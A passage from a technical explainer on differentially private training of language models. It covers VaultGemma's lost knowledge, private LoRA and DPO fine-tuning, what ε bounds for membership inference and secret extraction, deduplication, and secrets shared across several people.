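| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

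VaultGemma scored below every non-private Gemma model on all three sets. On science it did no better than GPT-2, which predates those articles.

None of the comparisons isolates the effect of private training. Gemma 2 2B shares VaultGemma's data mixture but is twice as large, while Gemma 3 1B is the same size but was trained on different data. Some of the AI topics, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 from February 2025, are also newer than Gemma 2's and VaultGemma's training data, so neither could have known about them. Still, VaultGemma trails both Gemma models by a similar margin on the science articles, so size or data alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

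### How often a fact must recur

In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues controlled how often each fact appeared. They invented facts about fictional places, such as the capital or currency of "zephyria", and trained the smallest GPT-2 on them for 15 epochs. Five facts appeared once per epoch, five appeared three times, and others appeared 7, 15, 30 or 60 times. They counted a fact as learned if the model gave the correct answer a probability of at least one half.

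Without noise, the pretrained GPT-2 learned even the facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε of about 13 and 6, it learned none of the facts, including those that appeared 60 times per epoch, or 900 times in total. A GPT-2 trained from scratch also learned none of them at these ε values.

We can infer little from these numbers about how often a fact must appear in a larger run. The training set had 580 sentences and the batch size was 64, so the noise-batch ratio was roughly 10,000 times VaultGemma's. A fact repeated 60 times per epoch contributed about seven gradients to each batch for about 140 steps. In VaultGemma's training, a fact that appears in one sequence out of 100,000 contributes about five gradients per batch, at similar σ, for 100,000 steps. A large run therefore probably needs a much smaller share of its data to mention a fact, although one in 100,000 of VaultGemma's sequences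 is still about 100,000 sequences.

VaultGemma learned some frequently repeated text. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, found that it could complete 7.6% of a set of such passages word for word.

### Whether the model is supposed to forget

Sinha and McKenna, in Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, treat the loss of rare facts as intended. If a fact appears in only one training sequence, the model should answer much like one that never saw it, while a fact that appears in many sequences should remain available. The formal guarantee is weaker than this, since ε = 2 allows one sequence to make an answer up to 7.4 times as likely.

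There is good reason to accept this loss, because DP-SGD cannot distinguish an obscure public fact from a private one. If one sequence gives the correct dose of a rare drug and another gives the dose a particular patient takes, any method that hides the second will also tend to hide the first.

Ramesh and colleagues object that failing to learn a fact is different from inventing one. In a hospital, a fluent false claim is more dangerous than missing information. A model that knows nothing about a topic could write something short or general, but their private models made specific false claims and often repeated them. Given the title "AlphaEvolve", the name of a Google coding system, the models at ε = 8 and ε = 16 described a video game.

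The results of Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise itself does not cause most of the invented claims. They also fine-tuned GPT-J on ordinary Wikipedia articles without the new ones and counted the claims that it repeated across several attempts. This model repeated 0.35 true claims for each false one on the AI topics and 0.89 on science. The private model at ε = 8 had almost the same ratios, 0.34 and 0.88. It behaved like a model that had never seen the new articles, which is the aim of the privacy guarantee. Language models trained without privacy also invent answers when they lack knowledge. Training the model to decline such questions might help, but they did not test this.

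However, intended forgetting explains only part of the loss. For a fact in 60 training sentences, the group rule turns ε = 6 into ε = 360, which places no practical limit on how well the model may learn it. The model in the frequency experiment failed to learn such facts because the noise was too large for its small batches, not because privacy required it. Part of VaultGemma's deficit on science topics is probably also unnecessary for privacy, since many web pages discuss the same concepts. Larger batches or more data could recover this part without raising ε.

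## Fine-tuning a model that was pretrained without privacy

Few developers have the data or hardware to train a language model from scratch with DP-SGD. Most private language models start from an open model pretrained on public text without privacy, and the developer uses DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on the private data. The guarantee covers the fine-tuning set but not the pretraining data.

### What the head start is worth

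Li and colleagues measured the benefit in 2021 on E2E, a set of about 42,000 restaurant descriptions. The model receives a table entry with a restaurant's name, food, price and area, and must turn it into a sentence. They trained GPT-2 small both from its published parameters and from random ones. These are the BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human-written sentences on a scale up to 100:

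| Privacy | Starting from pretrained GPT-2 | Starting from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 3 | 61.5 | 15.5 |
| ε = 8 | 63.2 | 24.2 |
| None | 69.5 | 65.7 |

Training from scratch instead of fine-tuning a pretrained model lowered the score by 4 points without privacy and by 46 points at ε = 3. A pretrained model already has English grammar and vocabulary, so fine-tuning mainly has to teach it the format of the task. Nearly every example shares that format, so their gradients largely agree and add up, while the noise doesn't. Fine-tuning also needs few steps, which leaves more of the privacy budget for each one.

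*Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Yu, Naik and colleagues, 2021) reported that RoBERTa-Large, a masked language model with 355 million parameters, reached 87.8% accuracy at ε = 6.7 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning without privacy gave 90.2%. Larger models were more accurate and lost less accuracy to privacy. RoBERTa-Base, about a third of the size, lost 4.1 points on MNLI, while RoBERTa-Large lost 2.4.

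Private fine-tuning favours larger models, unlike private training from scratch, because a larger pretrained model starts with more knowledge that used none of the privacy budget.

### Fine-tuning with LoRA

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the pretrained weights as they are and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W with a rows and b columns, the model uses

W + L·R,

where L has a rows and r columns, R has r rows and b columns, and r, the rank, is small. One attention matrix in GPT-2 small has 768 × 768 entries, or about 590,000. At rank 4, L and R together have 6,144. Correcting two such matrices in each of the 12 layers gives about 0.15 million trainable parameters out of 125 million.

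For a private LoRA run, the developer freezes the pretrained weights and attaches L and R to the chosen layers. Either L or R starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one. DP-SGD then runs as usual, with record-level or user-level protection, but computes gradients and adds noise only for L and R. After training, the developer publishes L and R, alone or merged into W. Merging is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

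LoRA greatly reduces the memory DP-SGD needs because the per-example gradients are much smaller. For RoBERTa-Large, Yu and colleagues needed 6.1 GB and 271 seconds per epoch with LoRA, compared with 27.9 GB and 715 seconds when training all parameters. Ghost clipping has since reduced the memory needed to train all parameters.

Whether LoRA improves accuracy is less clear. The noise vector for GPT-2 small is about 29 times shorter at rank 4 than in full training, and Yu and colleagues argue that noise in every direction could erase what the model learned in pretraining. They reported that RoBERTa-Base reached 83.5% on MNLI with LoRA and only 53.1% with full private training. Li and colleagues then got about 83% with full training at a similar ε, using larger batches and full numerical precision, and Yu and colleagues attributed their own low result to bad settings and precision problems.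 On E2E, Li and colleagues found that full training beat LoRA at ε = 3, by 61.5 to 58.2, and matched it at ε = 8. The main argument for LoRA is therefore that it needs fewer computing resources.

The batch size and learning rate deserve more attention than the choice between these methods. Li and colleagues got their best models with large batches and a learning rate much higher than is usual for fine-tuning. When they reused settings on another dataset, they kept the sampling rate q the same instead of the batch size. With ten times as many records, the batch is then ten times larger while σ stays about the same for the same number of steps, so the noise-batch ratio falls tenfold.

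### Results on newer open models

Google DeepMind's tutorial for Gemma 3, in the version with four billion parameters, gives a complete recipe. The private data is SAMSum, which has 14,732 chat dialogues with summaries. The run uses rank 32, sequences of 512 tokens, an effective batch of 1,024, three epochs, a learning rate of 0.003 and C = 0.001, with ε = 4 and δ = 2 × 10⁻⁵. This comes to about 43 updates, compared with VaultGemma's 100,000. ROUGE scores measure the overlap between the model's summaries and the reference summaries, by single words, word pairs and longest common sequence:

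| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.341 | 0.127 | 0.263 |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 4 | 0.487 | 0.251 | 0.412 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.512 | 0.273 | 0.433 |

Private fine-tuning kept about 85% of the improvement. Some of that improvement was probably in style, which is the easiest thing to learn privately. For instance, before fine-tuning, the model ended its summaries with a stray control marker. When Ramesh and colleagues tried to teach GPT-J new facts with private LoRA, most of the benefit disappeared.

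The tutorial's data pipeline is not safe to copy. It shuffles the dialogues within a buffer of 2,048 and cuts them into equal batches. If the library sets the noise assuming Poisson subsampling, as most do, the true ε may be higher than 4. By a rough calculation, σ is about 0.9, and a bound that ignores the random order would give an ε of around 9.

Ramesh and colleagues used batches of 4,096 and rank 4, and each private model took about 24 hours on one A100 GPU. They also multiplied the correction L·R by a much larger factor than usual, raising the LoRA setting that controls it from 32 to 512, and kept the learning rate low. As they point out, this amplifies the correction without adding noise to the gradients. But it also multiplies the noise already accumulated in L and R, so its effect should be much like that of a higher learning rate.

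Researchers are still looking for better sets of parameters to train. *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026) replaces LoRA's two matrices with a chain of smaller tensors that has about 65,600 parameters. It achieved lower perplexity than LoRA on the Enron e-mails and the PTB text corpus at every ε tested, and full fine-tuning's lead over the methods that train few parameters narrowed under DP-SGD. The comparison uses the best of 16 configurations for each method, and a developer who chose a configuration that way on private data would have to include the search in the privacy accounting. *DP-SelFT* (2026) instead trains a selected part of the original weights.

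### Preference training

Developers also train chat models on human preferences. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each example has a prompt and two answers, one of which an annotator has marked as better. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

DP-SGD has worked badly for direct preference optimization (DPO). In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) applied it to the open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 161,000 dialogues that Anthropic collected for preference training. Even at ε = 16, one epoch lowered the loss only from 0.693 (ln 2, the chance-level loss) to 0.688, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 0.62. The model favoured the chosen answer in 55% of test pairs after DP-SGD, compared with 64% after ordinary DPO. Changing the clipping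 norm C from 0.1 to 100 made no clear difference, and Jiang and colleagues saw similar results with two other models of about this size.

Training also took six times as long. Large models usually depend on sharding, which splits the parameters, gradients and optimiser data across several GPUs, so no GPU holds one example's complete gradient for clipping. Jiang and colleagues had to keep a full copy of all this data on each GPU, which took more than 80 GB for this model, and larger models ran out of memory.

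The result probably understates how well DP-SGD can perform. Jiang and colleagues state that all their experiments used batches of 64 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the settings for ordinary DPO. Li and colleagues had found that small batches with small learning rates are the worst combination for private fine-tuning. The memory figures also suggest that the run trained all the parameters. A fairer test would use LoRA, a much higher learning rate and batches in the thousands. *PrivMedChat* (2026) uses LoRA for preference training in medical dialogue.

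PrivDPO, proposed by Jiang and colleagues, protects only the annotator's choice. Two datasets are adjacent if they contain the same text and differ only in one reversed preference. Let v be the direction in parameter space that makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. If the annotator chose the first answer, the example moves the model along v in proportion to ψ, a number between 0 and 1 that is high when the model still leans towards the rejected answer. If the annotator chose the second, the coefficient is ψ − 1 instead. Since the text alone determines v, the choice affects only this coefficient, which has two possible values exactly 1 apart.

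PrivDPO randomises that number. It replaces ψ with

- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), or
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability 1/(e^ε + 1).

At the start of training ψ = 0.5, so with ε = 1 the example moves the model by 1.08 along v with probability 0.73 and by 1.08 in the opposite direction with probability 0.27. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, these probabilities would be swapped. Each outcome's probability would then change by a factor of 0.73/0.27 ≈ e, the most that ε = 1 allows. The average movement is still 0.5 along v, so the random errors tend to cancel over a batch.

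An implementation of PrivDPO can multiply each example's loss by a random weight, so it needs no per-example gradients and works with sharding. Because each preference gets its own randomness, the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on how batches are drawn. At ε = 1, the Qwen model favoured the chosen answer in 63.6% of test pairs, compared with 64.8% for ordinary DPO. Flipping some preferences at random before training gave 60.3%. PrivDPO also worked on a model with 32 billion parameters, and training took about as long as ordinary DPO.

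An ε of 1 that covers only the preference is a much weaker guarantee than an ε of 1 from DP-SGD. It assumes that the attacker already knows the prompt and both answers, so it offers no protection if the model memorises them. That is reasonable when annotators compare summaries of public posts, but not when a company trains on its users' conversations, where a prompt may describe an illness. Before DPO, Jiang and colleagues fine-tune the model on both answers equally and without noise. This step reveals nothing about the preference, but it gives the model another chance to memorise the text.

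The guarantee also covers each preference separately rather than everything one annotator contributed. Someone who labelled 200 pairs has a combined guarantee of ε = 200, and each further epoch adds its full ε to that total. Jiang and colleagues leave user-level protection to future work.

### Choosing the public data privately

Public pretraining helps most when the public text resembles the private text, but testing the resemblance uses the private data. In October 2026, Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, showed how to make that choice under the same guarantee as the fine-tuning. Their method, DP-MixMin, has four stages:

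1. Train a small model on each public source separately.
2. Average the small models' predictions with one weight per source, and use DP-SGD on part of the private data to find the weights that predict it best.
3. Pretrain the real model on public text drawn in those proportions.
4. Fine-tune it with DP-SGD on the rest of the private data.

Stage 2 learns only 16 numbers when there are 16 sources, so it tolerates noise well. Stages 2 and 4 use different people's records, so each person's ε is the larger of the two stages' values, not their sum. Splitting the records this way leaves less data for fine-tuning.

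Chen and colleagues tested this with user-level privacy on e-mails sent by 148 Enron employees. The public sources came from the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. At ε = 1, perplexity was 19.88 after pretraining on equal shares of every source and 16.78 after pretraining on the learned mixture. Raising ε to 5 with equal shares lowered perplexity less, to 18.24. On mathematical web pages, raising ε from 1 to 5 with equal shares lowered perplexity only from 14.05 to 14.02, while the learned mixture reached 12.22 at ε = 1.

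These models are small. The main one had 355 million parameters, and Chen and colleagues fine-tuned only its last two layers and its output layer. The method also requires choosing the mixture before pretraining, so a hospital that downloads a finished model can't use it as it stands. The hospital could perhaps continue pretraining on a chosen mixture, but Chen and colleagues did not test that. The results varied a lot between runs when stage 2 had only 10% of the users.

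### Whether public data is really public

The discussion so far treats pretraining data as harmless. In *Position*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) object that publicly accessible web text can still contain private information. Their main example is Peter W., a real person whose phone number GPT-2 had memorised from an online document. Suppose a company fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages at ε = 0.1 and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. The model can still complete Peter's phone number, and the company can only reply that his number was not in the data it chose to protect.

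Some pretraining text was never meant to be public. GPT-2's training data included a chat log of several thousand messages whose participants probably did not know it had been published. Tramèr and colleagues worry that people who find their details in a "private" model will also stop trusting differential privacy where it covers all the data, as in a census.

Yu and colleagues had already answered part of this in a footnote. They argued that the pretrained models are public, so any harm to the people in their training data has already happened, and the fine-tuned model reveals nothing about those people that an attacker could not get from the original. Tramèr and colleagues reply that a new product can expose the information to people who would never have looked for it, much as doxing does harm even when it only gathers details that were already online. The footnote's argument also doesn't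 apply to a developer who is about to pretrain a new model. I find the objection convincing as a criticism of how companies describe such models, but it does not weaken the protection for the fine-tuning data.

Their second objection concerns the evidence that private fine-tuning works. A benchmark can overlap with the pretraining data in several ways:

- The same texts can be in both. The Enron e-mails are part of the Pile, a large public collection on which developers pretrained the Pythia and GPT-Neo models, so fine-tuning those models "privately" on Enron repeats text they have already seen.
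- The texts can differ but come from the same kind of source, as when a developer pretrains on web pages and fine-tunes on other web pages. Every class in the image benchmark CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet, a common pretraining set. OpenAI's CLIP model classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 correctly without any fine-tuning, which amounts to ε = 0.
- Nobody outside the company may be able to check. Google has not published Gemma 3's pretraining data, so SAMSum could be in it.

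Hospital notes may be unlike anything on the web, in which case a benchmark of this kind overstates how well the method will work on them. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge a later result that counts against this concern, in which private fine-tuning on chest X-rays came close to non-private accuracy, but note that it was not compared with private training from scratch. Chen and colleagues made that comparison and found that public pretraining helped. However, their public data also consisted of chest X-rays, so the experiment provides little evidence about general web data.

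Overlap between the pretraining and fine-tuning data may also affect leakage. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia 1B at ε = 8 and ran a membership attack, for which a score of 0.5 is chance. The attack averaged 0.78 on data similar to the Pile, the model's pretraining data, and 0.73 on dissimilar data. New text from the same source as Pile text leaked as much as text already in the Pile. On dissimilar data, the attack scored 0.64 against LoRA and 0.77 against full fine-tuning.

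These gaps are hard to interpret. At ε = 0.1, the average scores were still above 0.6, although a correct guarantee for randomly chosen records would limit them to about 0.55. Part of the scores may therefore come from differences between the member and non-member texts, from related records, or from an error in the training.

The most direct answer to the first objection is to change the pretraining. Li and colleagues recommend more carefully curated public corpora. The Common Pile is a step in that direction, though openly licensed text can still name people. A developer can also start from VaultGemma, which has a sequence-level privacy guarantee for its web data but is a weaker model.

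Tramèr and colleagues raise a third problem, which fine-tuning cannot solve. The largest pretrained models don't fit on a phone or laptop, so users must send their text to a company's servers. A smaller model that runs on the user's device can protect users better, even if it was fine-tuned with a larger ε.

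## What a given ε rules out, and when it rules out nothing

The ε and δ of a DP-SGD run limit how often any attacker can succeed, given how often they would succeed if the protected record had not been in the training data. The limit depends heavily on what the attacker is after. At ε = 8, an attacker may be able to tell almost perfectly whether a particular person's record was in the data, yet have only a few chances in a million of recovering a random nine-digit number from it.

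### Limits on membership inference

A membership attacker examines the model and answers yes or no. Take the set S in the definition to be all the models that lead to a yes. With Jane's record in the data, the probability of a yes is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR). Without it, the probability is the false-positive rate (FPR). The definition then becomes

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The same argument for the "no" answers, with the two datasets swapped, gives TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − FPR − δ), which is the tighter limit when ε is large.

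Attackers usually need a low false-positive rate. Suppose an insurer uses a membership inference attack to screen 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom were patients at the clinic that trained the model on their records. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack wrongly flags about 99 people. At ε = 2 it can correctly flag at most about 7 patients on average, so most of the people it flags were not patients. At ε = 8 the guarantee doesn't rule out an attack that flags nearly all 1,000.

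| ε, at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, from ε and δ alone | Highest TPR if the run follows a Gaussian curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 7.7% |

The last column assumes that the run's privacy curve matches that of Gaussian differential privacy, which is close to true for many runs with plenty of noise and many steps. For such a run, ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to μ of about 1.66, and the limit on the TPR is Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. As in the calculation by Gomez and colleagues, the full curve rules out far more than the single (ε, δ) pair does. *VaultGemma*'s small σ and tiny sampling rate give its curve a different shape, so a developer with similar settings should compute the limit from the accountant's output.

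### Limits on extracting a secret

Suppose that Jane's record contains a random nine-digit number and that the attacker knows all the rest of the training data. If a blank record replaced hers, the model would carry no information about the number, and any guess would be right with probability p = 10⁻⁹. Now let S contain the outcomes that lead to a correct guess. The definition limits the attacker's chance of success to

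e^ε · p + δ.

When δ = 0, an attacker who sees the model can reconstruct a training example with probability at most p·e^ε, where p is the success rate of the best attacker who ignores the model (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022, *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*). For p = 10⁻⁹, this bound is about 7 in a billion at ε = 2, 3 in a million at ε = 8, 0.9% at ε = 16 and about a half at ε = 20.

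If the guarantee uses replacement adjacency, a slightly tighter formula is available. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, limit the chance of success to

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p).

At ε = 20 this gives about a third for the nine-digit number. It also gives sensible answers for secrets that are easy to guess, where e^ε · p would exceed 1:

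| Secret | Chance of guessing it | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 2 | Limit at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two equally likely diagnoses | 50% | 73% | 88% | 99.97% |
| One of ten equally likely values | 10% | 23% | 45% | 99.7% |
| A random four-digit PIN | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.07% | 23% |

An attacker who can check guesses, for example on a login page, has a higher p. A thousand guesses at the nine-digit number multiply p by 1,000 and raise the limit at ε = 8 from 3 in a million to 3 in a thousand. The limit is the same whether the attacker makes up the guesses or takes them from a thousand samples of the model's output.

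Solving the formula for ε gives a rough way to choose it. To keep the chance of extraction below r, ε must be at most ln(r/p). For r = 1%, this limit is 16.1 for the nine-digit number but only 4.6 for the PIN.

People do not choose secrets at random, however. Swanberg and colleagues defined the attacker's advantage as the increase in the chance of guessing a secret that comes from access to the model, divided by the largest possible increase. They then found the largest ε that keeps this advantage at or below 5% for the most exposed secret of each kind, at δ = 10⁻⁵. For a random nine-digit number, it was 17.8. For names in the Enron e-mails, whose probabilities they estimated with GPT-2 from the surrounding text, it was 2.37. For nine-digit passwords, which they assumed to follow a distribution with a few very popular choices, it was 0.25.

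By their formula, these answers correspond to a guessing rate of about 0.5% for the most likely name and 18% for the most popular password. The password is a weak reason to train at ε = 0.25, since an attacker would try "123456789" first anyway and its owner can change it. Names, illnesses and family circumstances are a better reason for a small ε, because they are often guessable and can't be replaced.

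The framework also covers attacks on many people at once. If 100,000 people each contribute one record with their own random number, an attacker can recover on average at most 0.3 numbers at ε = 8 and at most about 880 at ε = 16. This calculation requires the secrets to be independent. If two spouses' records contain the same address, neither spouse's guarantee limits what the attacker can learn about the address from both records.

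### When δ swamps the limit

VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ hardly changes any of these figures. With δ = 10⁻⁵, a common choice for fine-tuning, the limit at ε = 2 rises from 7 in a billion to 1 in 100,000.

Most of this increase comes from summarising the whole run with one pair of numbers. Balle and colleagues also give a limit that uses the Rényi cost r of the run at order α and needs no δ:

(p · e^r)^((α−1)/α).

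In the 2016 example of Abadi and colleagues, with σ = 4, q = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, the Rényi ε at α = 20 was 0.653. For the nine-digit number, the formula gives a bound of 5 in a billion, while the published pair for the same run, ε = 1.26 and δ = 10⁻⁵, gives a weaker bound of 1 in 100,000. Saving the Rényi values after training is therefore useful even if the developer never trains on the data again.

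### Why a large ε can still prevent reconstruction

An ε of 8 allows an attacker's odds to grow by a factor of at most e^8, or about 2,981. That is far more than the factor of about 20 needed to go from even odds to 95% sure that Jane's record was in the data. Recovering a random nine-digit number is much harder, because raising the odds from one in a billion to even takes a factor of about e^20.7, or a billion.

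Membership inference is the easiest case of reconstruction for the attacker. Balle and colleagues prove that a procedure must be differentially private if it resists reconstruction well enough even when the attacker has narrowed the record down to any two candidates. When more candidates remain, a larger ε still protects the record.

Their experiments are consistent with this. They attacked image classifiers, assuming that the attacker knew every training image except one. The attacker trained many similar models, each with a different image in place of the missing one, and then trained a second network to reconstruct the missing image from a model's parameters. This recovered recognisable images from classifiers trained without differential privacy. When the classifiers were trained with DP-SGD, the attack failed even at values of ε far too large to prevent membership inference.

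An attack may fail only because it is weak, so Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, built stronger attacks and derived a tighter limit on reconstruction success. An attacker who saw every noisy gradient did far better than one who saw only the final model, but reconstructions of handwritten digits still became good only at an ε between 100 and 1,000, and those of small colour photographs between 1,000 and 10,000. These attackers had no shortlist of likely images. With a shortlist of ten, success rates came close to the theoretical limit at much smaller values of ε.

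They compute this limit directly from σ, q and the number of steps:

1. Simulate the noisy measurements many times as if the record were absent.
2. For each simulated run, calculate how much likelier the result would be with the record present.
3. Keep the fraction p of runs where this ratio is highest.
4. Add up the ratios of the runs kept and divide by the total number of runs.

The result is the largest probability that an outcome can have with the record present if its probability without the record is p. With ten candidates, p is 0.1 and a million simulations are plenty. The nine-digit number would need many billions of simulations. When every step uses all the data, this maximum is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + √T/σ) for T steps, so no simulation is necessary.

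The limit on an attacker's success rate can vary a lot for the same ε. Hayes and colleagues fixed ε = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 100 steps, and adjusted σ to match each sampling rate q. With ten candidates, the highest possible success rate was about 20% at q = 0.01 and 35% at q = 0.99. Their attack reached about 15% and 32%, respectively. The formula that uses ε alone gives a limit of 86%.

This finding matters for fine-tuning on small datasets, where the large batches that improve the model also raise q and may weaken protection against reconstruction. McKenna and colleagues' advice to compare more than ε when choosing a batch size therefore applies here too.

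An ε of 16 does not guarantee that text is safe, because an attacker seldom needs the whole record. Balle and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car, where revealing the number plate is a breach even if the attacker gets the background wrong. Similarly, the sensitive content of a thousand-word clinical note may be a single yes or no.

More recent work tries to measure how uncertain the sensitive part is. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) describes how to calculate a limit on reconstruction from the sampling rate and noise of every step in every run on the protected data, and from an estimate, based on samples, of how unpredictable the data is. A developer can also start from the required protection and solve for σ. For text, the difficult part is still deciding which feature to protect.

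### How repeated text uses up the guarantee

All the limits so far assume that the secret occurs in one privacy unit. If it occurs in k units, the group rule applies and the limits weaken quickly, as this table shows for a nine-digit number under VaultGemma's guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sequence:

| Sequences containing the number | ε for the group | δ for the group | Limit on extraction |
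|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 in a billion |
| 3 | 6 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 in 10 million |
| 5 | 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 in 100,000 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.00013 | 0.13% |
| 9 | 18 | 0.0088 | 7% |
| 11 | 22 | 0.59 | none |

Seven copies is realistic, since VaultGemma's sampler could draw the same document up to seven times. Repeating text within one sequence does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because DP-SGD clips the gradient of the whole sequence once.

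The group rule is much looser than necessary for DP-SGD, as it is for several records from one person. In *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025) use an exact comparison for a secret that occurs in k examples. In units of C, the attacker sees noise with standard deviation σ without the secret, and the same noise shifted by the number of those examples in the batch with it. In VaultGemma's run, each sequence enters only about four to six of the 100,000 batches, so any two of seven copies rarely land in the same batch. The seven copies then behave much like one sequence with seven times the sampling rate.

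A rough calculation on this basis lowers the limit for seven copies from 0.13% to below one in a million, and the limit would disappear at around 100 copies instead of 11. A reader who knows only ε and δ cannot make this calculation, which is another good reason to publish σ, the sampling rate and the number of steps.

Neither calculation gives a useful limit on an attacker's chance of success when a string occurs thousands of times. The attack may still fail, because the noise can keep the model from learning the string, as in the fact-frequency experiment of Ramesh and colleagues.

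Ganesh and colleagues propose limiting the repetition of secrets before training. In their example, a trading company fine-tunes a code assistant on its own code, which includes algorithms that most employees must not see. The company lists its secrets, marks which files contain each one, and sets the highest acceptable chance that each could be reconstructed. An optimisation program then weights the files to keep as much data as possible while capping the total weight of the files that contain any one secret. Files with low weight enter batches less often, and files with zero weight never do.

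They tested this on the abstracts of 1.7 million scientific papers. Their stand-ins for secrets were 100,000 uncommon words, most of which occurred in 50 to 100 abstracts. The capped data needed about an eighth as much noise as the full data for the same protection, and the loss on held-out text was about 7.5% lower. The model was tiny, and they calculated the noise as if the dataset and batches were ten times larger.

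The approach assumes that each secret's existence is public and only its content needs protection. It also requires a list of secrets, which Ganesh and colleagues call perhaps the most challenging part of using their definition. A company can plausibly list the secrets in its own code, but nobody can list those in a trillion tokens of web text.

### What removing duplicates does

Deduplication keeps one copy of each repeated text, which lowers k without anyone needing to know what is secret. For the nine-digit number above, going from seven copies to one lowers the group-rule limit from 0.13% to 7.5 in a billion.

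Deduplicating the training data also helps without differential privacy. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated sequences with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times more often than sequences with one copy. They then compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on web text and one on the same text without repeated passages. The second model reproduced about a twentieth as much of its training text.

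Many developers remove only exact copies of whole documents. In web datasets cleaned this way, Kandpal and colleagues still found millions of 400-character passages, such as quotations and advertisements, that each occurred at least ten times.

Near-duplicates are harder to catch than exact copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment that planted ten copies of a sequence in the training data, with a few tokens replaced in each. A membership attack on the original sequence scored 0.87 on average with four tokens replaced and 0.90 with exact copies, where 0.5 is chance. The paper also shows that four or eight well-spaced replacements leave no shared run long enough to be found by a deduplication tool that looks for identical stretches of 50 tokens. Documents made from templates, such as discharge letters and invoices, naturally vary in this way.

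The formal guarantee doesn't depend on how many tokens change. A phone number that occurs in ten versions of a letter occurs in ten units, however different the letters look. To find k for a particular kind of secret, a developer should therefore count the units that contain each secret, for instance by searching the dataset for every phone number.

Deduplication is also a computation on the private data, and it can let one original record affect many training records. Suppose a letter resembles 20 others that do not resemble each other, and the tool keeps that letter and removes the 20. Without that letter, all 20 would stay, so adding it changes 21 training records. As with VaultGemma's packing, the stated ε applies to the data after processing. A hospital that wants a guarantee for each original record should deduplicate only within each patient's notes, where the choice cannot affect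 anyone else.

### Secrets that belong to several people

User-level privacy treats all of one person's records as one unit, but it doesn't cover what others write about that person. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee et al., 2022) gives the example of Alice, who texts Bob about her divorce. Bob then mentions it in a message to Charlie. Removing everything Alice wrote leaves Bob's message in the data. Treating each conversation as a unit also fails, because Bob's conversation with Charlie is a separate unit.

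The loss is modest when a secret has two authors, but some secrets have far more. Brown and colleagues point to the Panama Papers, leaked financial documents that more than 300 journalists discussed confidentially for over a year before publication. At ε = 1 per journalist, the guarantee for what all 300 wrote is ε = 300, which rules out nothing. A combined ε of 1 would require about 0.003 per journalist, and the noise this takes would probably prevent the model from learning much. Deduplication would not help, because the messages share a subject but hardly any wording.

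Differential privacy effectively treats widely shared information as less sensitive, which Brown and colleagues argue is often wrong. For example, a company's credit-card number remains secret no matter how many employees use it. Brown and colleagues consider a guarantee for each secret ideal, but someone would have to decide what each secret includes, such as whether a remark about custody of the children is part of a secret about a divorce.

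They conclude that developers should train public models only on text intended for the public, and adapt them to private text only for the user who owns it. The argument is strong for a general chatbot trained on other people's messages, but weaker for a hospital, where the records usually show whom each note is about. The hospital can group notes by patient instead of by author, so that the guarantee covers what several doctors wrote about the same person. Mentions of that patient in a relative's notes would still fall outside that patient's group.

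### People who are not in the data

Brown and colleagues found an Enron e-mail in which an employee sent his wife's social security number to a colleague. She wrote none of the e-mails, so no sender-level unit belongs to her. The guarantee still gives her number some protection, because it covers everything in her husband's e-mails, including information about other people. If he is the only sender who wrote the number, the limit on extracting it is the same as for a secret of his own. If the colleague forwarded it, two units contain it and the group rule applies.

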